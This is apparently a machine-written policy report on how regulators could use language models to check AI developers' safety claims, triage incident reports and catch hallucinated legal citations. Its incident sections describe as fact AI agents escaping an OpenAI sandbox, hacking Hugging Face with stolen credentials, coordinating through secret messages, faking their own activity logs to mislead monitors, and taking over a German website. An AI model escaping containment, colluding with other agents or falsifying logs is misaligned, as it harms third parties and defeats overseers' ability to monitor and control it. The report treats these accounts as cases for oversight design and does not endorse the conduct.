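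Scores in honest reports often differ. In their Evaluation Cards collection, Reuel and colleagues found that when more than one organisation had reported a score for the same model and measure, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A program that flagged every such case would send about half of these comparisons to a person, though test setup could explain many of the differences.

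The more common problem is the lack of a second result to compare. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in the collection. A regulator should record those claims as "unchecked", because "consistent" would imply that somebody had confirmed them.

Earlier software often mistook compatible statements in privacy policies for contradictions. Language models may do better, but an agency should test its own system. Staff could take 100 claims they have already matched with evidence and change a date, number or model version in 25 of them. In another 25, they could change only the test setup or the release stage. The first group measures how many contradictions the system catches, and the second measures how often it mistakes a difference in conditions for a contradiction. Real contradictions will usually be less obvious than planted ones, so the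 system may catch fewer of them than the test suggests.

The software's name matching also needs testing. Reuel and colleagues found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". People's names vary too. Fortune called the Midas Project's founder Tyler Johnston in its February article and Tyler Johnson in its July one. The software will miss relevant evidence if it treats such variants as different names, but it will produce false contradictions if it merges two versions of a model.

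### What reporting standards would add

Many false contradictions would be easy to rule out if developers reported their test conditions in a standard form. Evaluation Cards trace each score to a benchmark, the part of it the tester used, and the scoring method. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" actually refers to the advanced section of a shorter test, MATH-500. The cards also have fields for settings such as the prompt and the maximum answer length. A simple program could then label two scores "not comparable" if one of these fields differed, without asking a language model to interpret a paragraph.

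But developers would have to fill in the fields. In the cases where Reuel and colleagues could pair a developer's report with an outsider's, the developers had supplied none of the basic settings and the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of them. STREAM, another reporting standard in their comparison, covers part of what a test report should contain but doesn't set a format for the data from each run. A regulator that wanted to compare scores automatically would need standards for both the report's contents and the data format.

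A form cannot reveal a result that the company left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings, and proposes that independent auditors check companies' claims using confidential records. OpenAI has started something similar. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If these groups publish enough detail, regulators will have a second source for some claims that now come only from OpenAI.

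Brundage and colleagues also recommend that an audit finding expire automatically when its main assumptions no longer hold. Similarly, when a developer changes a model or its safeguards, a regulator could reset every claim on its list that depends on the old version to "unchecked".

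## Sorting incident reports by urgency

An official can read a short incident report in a few minutes, so a language model saves little time on one report. It is more useful when there are many, because someone has to decide which to read first and notice when two concern the same event. Both tasks depend on the legal definition of an incident, which is very different in California and the EU.

### What developers must report in California

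SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the text in AGORA:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

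A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

The first three kinds therefore require actual harm. If a thief copied a leading model's weights but nobody had yet been hurt, the theft would not meet the first definition. Lawmakers added this requirement late in the process. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists an amendment made to address opposition, which limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

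A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be the police, so Cal OES may learn of the most urgent cases second-hand. Cal OES may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require developers to send California anything.

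The state's form has to cover only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers can amend a report when they learn more. Members of the public use the same portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Cal OES will have to avoid counting one event twice in its annual summaries, which are due from January 2027.

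### What developers must report in Europe

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives signatories specific deadlines for the first report:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
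| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, which can be well after the incident. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

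These deadlines are a poor guide to which report an official should read first. A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, presumably because an attack can spread while the company investigates. An official who sorted reports by deadline would put every cyberattack, however small, ahead of every death.

The first report must cover seven items, including the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and the company's response. A root cause analysis can come later. The company must record anything it doesn't know yet, which helps a model distinguish unknown facts from ones the company left out. The Commission published a template with matching fields in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

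It is less clear how severe an incident must be. The Commission has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* notes that the draft applies only to high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested both sets of rules. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models ran in a sandbox, a closed test environment, whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials among other methods, because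 it might have stored the test answers.

Many copies of the models were working at once as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of them found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July it announced that an automated campaign had carried out more than 17,000 actions on its systems within hours. OpenAI had not then connected the attack with its own test. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, according to a background paper from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

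Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told California legislators on 10 August that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold, so OpenAI didn't have to report it. He said the state knew about this incident, and similar ones at Anthropic and Meta, only because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. When a legislator asked whether the portal had received any reports, Snow did not give a number, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

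In Europe, a cyberattack is in the five-day category of the Code, which OpenAI has signed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The reporting duty already applied in July, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August.

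Reporting has been uneven since then. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later discovery known as the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in touch with the company. OpenAI did report another case, in which thousands of its agents allegedly took over a German website in May (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)).

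### A procedure for sorting reports

A model can help at six points, but a person should make the decision at most of them:

| Step | What the model does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the facts | Fills in fixed fields, each with a quotation or "not stated" | Which missing facts to ask for |
| Test the legal definitions | Marks each condition "met", "not met" or "unclear" | Whether the law required a report |
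| Find duplicates and related events | Suggests links | Whether two reports describe one event |
| Assign urgency | Proposes a level, and may raise it later | Whether to lower it |
| Route the report | Alerts the official on duty | Who acts, and whether to tell another agency |
| Search earlier reports | Lists similar cases | Whether they form a pattern |

A model should never close a report by itself. It also should not merge two reports or conclude that an incident falls outside the law, because after either step an official may have no reason to look at the report again.

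**Facts.** The fields can combine California's four with the Code's longer list. An agency should add three that neither law asks for directly: whether the harm is continuing, whether the developer has fixed the cause, and whether other companies use the same software. If the developer has written only "we have contained the incident", the field for whether it has fixed the cause should read "not stated".

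**Definitions.** It is safer to test each condition separately than to ask whether a report meets the definition as a whole. SB 53's fourth kind of incident shows why. In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. With that fact included, the conditions look like this:

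| Condition | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques | Agents faked parts of their logs | Met |
| It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | False logs would mislead anyone monitoring the agents | Probably met |
| This was not in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test was designed to measure hacking | Unclear |
| It showed materially increased catastrophic risk | The Act sets no measure for this | Unclear |

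The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED reported that the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but it may not cover a hacking test. If a model had answered a single question about the whole definition, it could easily have relied on the word "evaluation" alone and returned a confident "no".

Snow gave his answer before the investigation came out, so the new evidence was a reason to look again. Cal OES may still have been right, because the last condition is a matter of judgement. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach connected with an AI company. An agency's software should reopen the legal test whenever someone adds a fact relevant to one of its conditions.

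Duplicate incident reports can have little wording in common. Hugging Face's July announcement described a malicious dataset that ran code on its servers, while OpenAI's described models escaping from a sandbox. If a regulator had received the two announcements as incident reports, they would have been duplicates, because they concern the same attack on the same victim.

In a third announcement, on 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This was a separate incident, but the description closely resembles the one OpenAI published a day later. A program that compared only the wording could pair the two OpenAI announcements and leave out Hugging Face's. A sorting program should compare victims, dates and affected systems before wording.

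One report can contain several incidents, because the Code lets a company add similar incidents to the report on the first one. The model should list each incident separately, or the agency will undercount them.

**Urgency.** Three levels are probably enough:

- *Immediate:* somebody is in danger, an attack is continuing, or a model or its weights are outside the developer's control.
- *Same day:* the harm has stopped, but the developer hasn't fixed the cause or other companies may have the same weakness.
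- *This week:* the harm has stopped and the developer has fixed the cause.

If a fact is missing, the report goes to the higher level. On 16 July, for example, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion but nobody had publicly identified its source, so the attacker could have been moving on to another company. That possibility would have justified "immediate". Five days later, the incident might have dropped to "same day", once an official had confirmed that OpenAI had contained its models.

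The wording of a report shouldn't affect its urgency level. A developer has reason to sound calm, and a worried member of the public may describe a chatbot's rude reply as an emergency. Fixed fields help because an ordinary program can assign the level from the answers in them.

Some models may refuse to read the most serious reports. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory scientist told the August hearing that when Hugging Face investigated the attack, safety guardrails stopped leading commercial models from processing the attack data. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A regulator's system should alert a person at once when a model refuses a report, and the agency should test its chosen model on realistic attack reports before relying on it.

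A report can matter even if the developer had no duty to file it. On 16 November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and also complained that the company had failed to give details of dozens of other incidents (Holtzclaw (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). If Cal OES's software had marked the attack "below threshold" and taken no further action, it would have set aside a case that another state office thought worth taking to court. The routing rules should therefore include other offices and other laws.

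One company's disclosure can lead another to find incidents of its own. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. An Anthropic manager told the hearing that in each case someone had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake.

A regulator can do something similar across companies. If a report describes a test environment with an unexpected route to the internet, the model can search earlier reports for the same weakness and draft a question for the other developers. Under the Code, signatories should also report any related patterns they have detected, such as data on near misses, when a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses may be the best early warnings. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity by its agents in May, two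 months before the attack.

### How many reports an official has to read

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 are critical. A model with 95% recall catches 19 and misses one. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 980 ordinary reports, it adds 98 false alarms. Officials then have to read 117 flagged reports, of which 19 (about 16%) are critical.

Many such systems give each report a score, and the agency chooses how high the score must be before a person reads the report. A lower threshold catches more critical reports but creates more work. The table shows the trade-off for the same model, assuming that scores for critical and ordinary reports follow bell curves of equal width and that each report takes 15 minutes to read:

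| False-alarm rate | Critical reports caught | False alarms | Reports to read | Hours | Critical reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 20 | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| 5% | 18 | 49 | 67 | 17 | 2 |
| **10%** | **19** | **98** | **117** | **29** | **1** |
| 20% | 19.6 | 196 | 216 | 54 | 0.4 |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% adds about 12 hours of reading and catches one more critical report. That seems well worth it if the report might concern stolen model weights. Raising the rate from 10% to 20% adds another 25 hours and catches an average of 0.6 more critical reports. An agency might still accept that, but it could also use those hours to check a sample of the reports the model had cleared.

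The agency won't know its model's recall very precisely. If the model catches 19 of 20 critical reports in a test, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. Real critical reports are so rare that staff will have to write most of the test cases, and invented reports may be easier to classify than real ones.

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports, so it can't leave those that score below a threshold unread, but it can use the scores to decide which to read first. In the example, two officials who each spend 35 hours a week on the reports would need about three and a half weeks to read all 1,000, so they might reach the missed critical report weeks late. Cal OES may decline to review reports from the public, so nobody might ever read those with low scores.

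With only a few reports a month, an official should read them all on the day they arrive and use the model to find duplicates and patterns. The number may not stay that low. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and others expect incidents to become more frequent as models improve, and they list the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years.

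Cybersecurity companies already use software to sort events on a far larger scale. Thomas McClellan of Palo Alto Networks told the August hearing that the company's security centre receives about 90 billion events a day. Software narrows these down to a few cases for a staff of 12 to 14 people. He also said customers who used to take two or three days to detect and respond to an incident now take less than ten minutes.

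McClellan's company sells this software, and he didn't say how many attacks it misses. Its task is also easier in some ways than a regulator's, because computer logs have a regular format and the same attacks recur often enough to provide plenty of examples. Incident reports are written in prose, and the next serious one may describe something nobody has seen before.

Rare events are hard to find even in logs. If each of Anthropic's three cases had involved a single log, a program that found all three but wrongly flagged 1% of the 141,000 logs would have produced about 1,410 false alarms.

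### Finding incidents that nobody reported

A sorting system can only rank the reports it receives. In July, KQED pointed out that among frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that a model had escaped containment, and that the others could have had incidents they hadn't disclosed. By 10 August, Snow's list of companies with such incidents also included Meta.

News monitoring can fill part of the gap. The Code already commits signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. A regulator could search the same sources:

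1. Software collects new articles, company posts and security notices every day.
2. The model groups the items that describe the same event and fills in the same fields as for an incident report.
3. A program compares each event with the reports that the agency has received.
4. An official looks at the events with no matching report and decides whether to contact a developer.

Grouping articles by event has to come early because few of them describe reportable incidents. If five of 10,000 did, a model with a 10% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,000 others. A major incident can also generate hundreds of articles, which an official needs to see as one event.

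The choice of search terms matters too. A search for OpenAI's name would probably have missed Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, because nobody had yet connected the attack with OpenAI. Searching for attacks by autonomous agents could have found it, since Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been predicting. An official could then have asked each frontier developer, up to five days before OpenAI's disclosure, whether it had been running hacking tests at the time of the attack.

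Monitoring fails when the victim doesn't notice an attack or chooses not to publicise it. The takeover of the German website happened in May, but the public didn't learn of it until Reuters reported it in September, so a regulator that relied on the news would have been about four months late.

Public accounts can also omit what a regulator most needs. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to 18 days of activity, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. The AI Office formally requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that their voluntary disclosures were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

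A broader reporting duty would reduce the need to rely on journalists. The Governor's recommendations of 18 November include wider incident reporting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had already asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. But a broader duty would also bring in more reports of minor incidents. If the 1,000 reports in the earlier example grew to 5,000 but still included only 20 critical ones, the same model would flag 517 reports, and fewer than 4% of its warnings would be right.

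## Errors, and how people should check the model's work

Lawyers have checked language models' work for longer than regulators have, and researchers have repeatedly tested legal research tools since 2024. These tools search a database of cases and statutes, then write an answer with citations. A model reviewing a safety framework similarly produces a conclusion and a passage that is supposed to support it.

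### The first independent test of legal research tools

In 2024 the two largest American legal publishers advertised their AI tools as nearly or completely free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't pick the ones the tools got wrong. Some came from bar exams, some concerned points on which courts disagree, and 22 contained a false assumption.

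An answer counted as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated more often than any of the tools that had one. Ask Practical Law AI appears as safe as Lexis+ AI only because it left so many questions without a full answer. It hallucinated in about 46% of its complete answers, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI.

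Both vendors objected. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, complained that the first version of the study had tested only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches how-to guides and was not meant for general legal research. But the company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). After the company granted access, the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy and that the study included kinds of question its customers rarely ask. Both results could be right, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and didn't claim to measure the error rate in everyday use.

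LexisNexis argued that the study defined hallucination too broadly. The company's promise of "hallucination-free" citations meant only that each link led to a real document. A regulator gets the same narrow assurance from software that confirms a quotation appears in a filing.

### Newer measurements

Those figures are out of date. LawNext reported that LexisNexis had replaced the version in the study before the results were published. An October 2025 test by the benchmarking company Vals AI found that ChatGPT and three specialised legal tools answered 79% to 81% of research questions accurately, compared with 71% for lawyers working without AI, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The lawyers did better on about a third of the question types, especially those that required reconciling conflicting authorities. Thomson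 Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part in the test.

A more detailed test appeared in August 2026. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined eight systems that answered questions about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code. They split each answer into separate claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if even one claim lacked support. The best system, GPT-5 with a keyword search, failed on 20% of the GDPR answers and 8% of the civil code answers. The worst failed on nearly half. (A stricter count, of contradicted claims only, somehow comes out higher than the broad count for several systems on the civil code, so the exact rates deserve some caution.)

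The best system's GDPR answers contained about 18 claims each, and only 1.5% of them were unsupported. A small mistake in a long answer is easy to overlook, which is a good reason to ask a model for short answers to narrow questions.

The search method mattered as much as the model. When Das and colleagues replaced the keyword search with one that matches meaning, GPT-5's failure rate on the GDPR rose from 20% to 36%, while GPT-4's fell from 31% to 20%. An agency therefore has to test the search software and the model together, and retest them if it changes either. None of the models in the study is current, so newer systems may well do better.

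Supplying the text of the law also reduces errors. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an expert found errors in 14.8% of the models' references to laws and 66.9% of their references to precedents. Every model made fewer errors when the prompt included the relevant law.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

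The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better models and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. But the fall may be smaller than it looks. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of its cases date from before 2026, so Charlotin must have found more than 200 of them after the December count. The counts for recent quarters could grow in the same way. The database also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it includes only cases in which a court noticed the error.

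Invented court cases are the easiest errors to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes newer research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on real decisions that no longer had legal force, or conceded points that the client could have contested. Looking up the citations would not reveal either error.

### Five errors to look for

In a review of a safety framework, an official should expect five kinds of error:

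| Error | Example | What automatic checks can do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | The model quotes a 24-hour deadline that isn't in the document | Exact matching catches it |
| Real quotation, wrong conclusion | A promise to "consider" outside testing becomes proof that it happens | A second model may object, but a person has to decide |
| Missed passage | The model reports that weight security is absent, but an appendix covers it | A section-by-section search finds some of these |
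| Misread legal term | The model accepts a passage on election misinformation as an assessment of "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines by deaths, injuries and damage | Supplying the definition prevents some of these; matching catches none |
| Unstable answer | The grade changes when staff reword the question | Repeated runs expose it but can't show which answer is right |

Magesh and colleagues found examples of the second and fourth. The Westlaw tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*. The passage it cited was real, but the court was only describing an announcement by the game's owner. A regulator's model could similarly mistake a company's summary of an outside critic's proposal for the company's own commitment. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+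 AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term.

Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinated answers, often even when it had found documents that seemed relevant.

### What the automatic checks miss

Exact matching takes little effort, and an agency should always use it. But in the ES-Trace study, every quotation passed this check and Gemma's scores still differed from the researchers' on almost a third of the items they graded.

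How the software responds when a quotation doesn't match the source also matters. If it asks the model to try again until a quotation passes, the model may eventually choose a real sentence that doesn't support the conclusion. If it lets the model paraphrase instead, the software has no quotation to check. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that the quotations in his filing didn't exist. He similarly submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

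A missing citation can be a sign that a claim is wrong. The Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything, perhaps because its software removed citations to overruled cases after the model wrote the sentence. The claims most likely to be wrong were therefore the hardest to check. An agency's program should send a person any finding that lacks a matching quotation.

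Repeated runs catch a different group of errors. Staff can ask each question three times, with different wording and the document's sections in a different order, and send every item with conflicting answers to an official. The wording should stay neutral. "Why does the framework omit outside assessors?" assumes that it does, and Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on questions with false assumptions. (The tools in the 2024 test usually handled such questions well, but both studies included few of them.)

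Asking a model the same question again can't expose a mistake it makes every time. Suppose a model gets 60 of 300 answers wrong, and 45 of the wrong answers stay the same however staff word the question. Asking each question three times can reveal at most 15 of the errors. The other 45 will look more reliable because the model has repeated them.

A second model from another company can catch some of the stable errors but, as with majority votes, not the ones both models make. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may share many errors. Suppose each of two models wrongly accepts 10% of inadequate passages. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 1% of those passages. If they share half their mistakes, both will accept 5%, and an official who assumed independence would underestimate that rate by a factor of five.

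An agency can measure how often two models make the same mistakes by using test documents that its own experts have graded. If each model makes 20 mistakes on 200 items, chance alone would produce about two shared mistakes. If they share 11, their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right, and officials still need to check the items on which both models agree. The text of a filing can also influence how a model reads it, which is another reason for a person to read the original.

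### Why people miss errors too

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny, even when evidence contradicts it. It affects experienced professionals. In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

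The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, and reading a mammogram differs from reading a safety framework. But expertise didn't fully protect these radiologists from bad suggestions, so an agency can't rely on senior officials to catch the model's mistakes.

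The threat of punishment doesn't always make people check AI output either. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court not to cite fake cases again, then did. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports research from March 2026 suggesting that service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

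Some changes to the routine should help:

- On a sample of items, the official grades the passage before seeing the model's grade.
- The screen shows the legal question and the surrounding paragraphs first, and the model's conclusion last.
- A supervisor adds some known errors to the queue and tells each official how many they caught.
- Officials have a daily limit on checks, so that they don't start approving everything late in the afternoon.

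Software can also direct reviewers' attention. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucinations as unavoidable and focuses on showing reviewers possible omissions and unsupported claims. Reviewers may then look only at what the software highlights, so some of the planted errors should be in text it doesn't highlight.

### Sampling the items the model has cleared

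Officials will look at the problems a model flags, but they also need to check some of the items it clears, because otherwise no person will review them. If an official checks 300 cleared items chosen at random and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among all the cleared items is below about 1%.

If 1% of the cleared items were wrong, each random check would have a 99% chance of finding no error. The chance of 300 checks all finding no error would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. For other sample sizes, if no check finds an error, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a good approximation of the 95% upper limit on the error rate.

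The cost depends on what the official has to do. Reading a quotation in context might take three minutes, while searching the document for exceptions or a contradictory passage might take ten:

| Checks with no errors | Error rate is probably below | Staff time at 3 minutes each | Staff time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 5 hours | 17 hours |
| **300** | **1%** | **15 hours** | **50 hours** |
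| 600 | 0.5% | 30 hours | 100 hours |

If the official finds one error in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and if they find two, to about 2.1%. Staff should also find out what caused each error and recheck every similar item, not just correct the one in the sample.

A review of all twelve published frameworks produces only about 300 answers, so officials should check every answer instead of sampling. Sampling becomes useful when an agency has thousands of items to check, such as public incident reports or several years of comparisons between versions.

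Even then, a clean sample can be misleading, most seriously when problems are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 required elements are missing, and the model marks 950 as present, nine of them wrongly. Under 1% of those 950 judgments are wrong, yet the model has missed nearly half of the omissions. An agency that cares about missed omissions also needs to test the model on documents from which staff have deleted passages.

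The limit also applies only to the whole batch. If staff split the 300 checks equally among 25 legal questions, each question gets 12 checks, and finding no errors in those 12 is compatible with an error rate as high as 22% for that question. Staff should take larger samples for the questions that matter most.

The calculation also assumes that officials notice every error. If automation bias makes them overlook half of the errors, the limit after 300 clean checks is 2% rather than 1%. The planted errors can be used to estimate the share that officials overlook. The count should restart from zero after any change to the model, prompt or search method, because the change can introduce new mistakes.

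Checking can use up much of the time that a model saves. Suppose an official working alone needs 15 minutes for each of the 300 answers, or 75 hours. With a model, the official might spend three minutes on each of the 240 answers that have a clear quotation and 15 minutes on each of the other 60, for a total of 27 hours. But if the official has to search for ten minutes to check each answer, the total is 50 hours, not counting the time to build and test the system.

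### Reasons, records and the right to respond

Courts have already set aside decisions over invented sources. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist, according to Charlotin's database. In May, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. A court could set aside a regulator's decision for the same reason.

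Authorities that use a language model still have the same legal duties to the companies they investigate. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions, to hear anyone they are about to treat adversely, and to let that person see their own file, subject to confidentiality. Under the AI Act, the Commission must also send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before imposing a fine. In California, the Attorney General has to prove a violation of SB 53 in court, where the company can contest the evidence.

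Officials should give a company reasons it can answer, such as "The framework describes audits of security controls in section 4, but no section describes how outsiders assess catastrophic risk." The company can't answer "The model graded this section absent." An official should be able to defend the reason without mentioning the model. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Officials could sign a similar statement for every passage they rely on. Software can help them check that a passage exists, but they have to read it to vouch that it is accurately cited.

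If a company challenges a finding, the agency should be able to show how it reached that finding. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions for researchers who use language models as judges, and many of them suit a regulator. They cover the model's version and settings, the date of use, the full prompt, how the system calculates its final score, whether the tests included hard cases, and what harm a wrong result could do. An agency should also keep the exact file it reviewed, the model's original answer, and any changes an official made, with the official's name.

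Saving the original answer is especially important with a commercial model, because the vendor may withdraw that version before the case reaches court. An open-weight model, by contrast, is one the agency can keep a copy of and run again. The agency's lawyers should decide in advance which of these records count as internal notes and which belong in the file that the company may see.

To respond, the company should get the draft finding, the legal requirement, the passages the official considered and a realistic deadline. It may point to a passage that both the model and the official missed, as companies often did when the Transparency Index team sent them draft scores. An official who hasn't relied on the model's grade should read the reply against the original document. The agency shouldn't just feed the reply back into the same model and accept its second answer, because then only the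 software that made the mistake has checked the reply.

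## What regulators have learned from their own generative AI tools

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a language model tool called Elsa since June 2025 to help its staff review company documents. Companies send the agency long, confidential applications to sell drugs and medical devices, which reviewers check against legal requirements, earlier filings and published research. Most of the figures FDA officials have given for Elsa concern its speed and popularity, not its accuracy.

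### What the FDA announced

The FDA launched Elsa, a chatbot that reads, summarises and drafts documents, on 2 June 2025. The agency's announcement listed tasks such as summarising reports of side effects and comparing drug labels. Staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical-trial plans and to choose which factories and other sites to inspect first. The announcement contains no accuracy figures.

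*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports the best-known claim about time savings, that a job that used to take two to three days now took six minutes. *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns* (McKay, 2025) reports that an FDA official made a similar claim in May, when the agency announced the results of a pilot. Nobody could check three days' work in six minutes, so the figure probably covers only the time to produce a draft. How much time the agency saves depends on how long the reviewer spends checking that draft.

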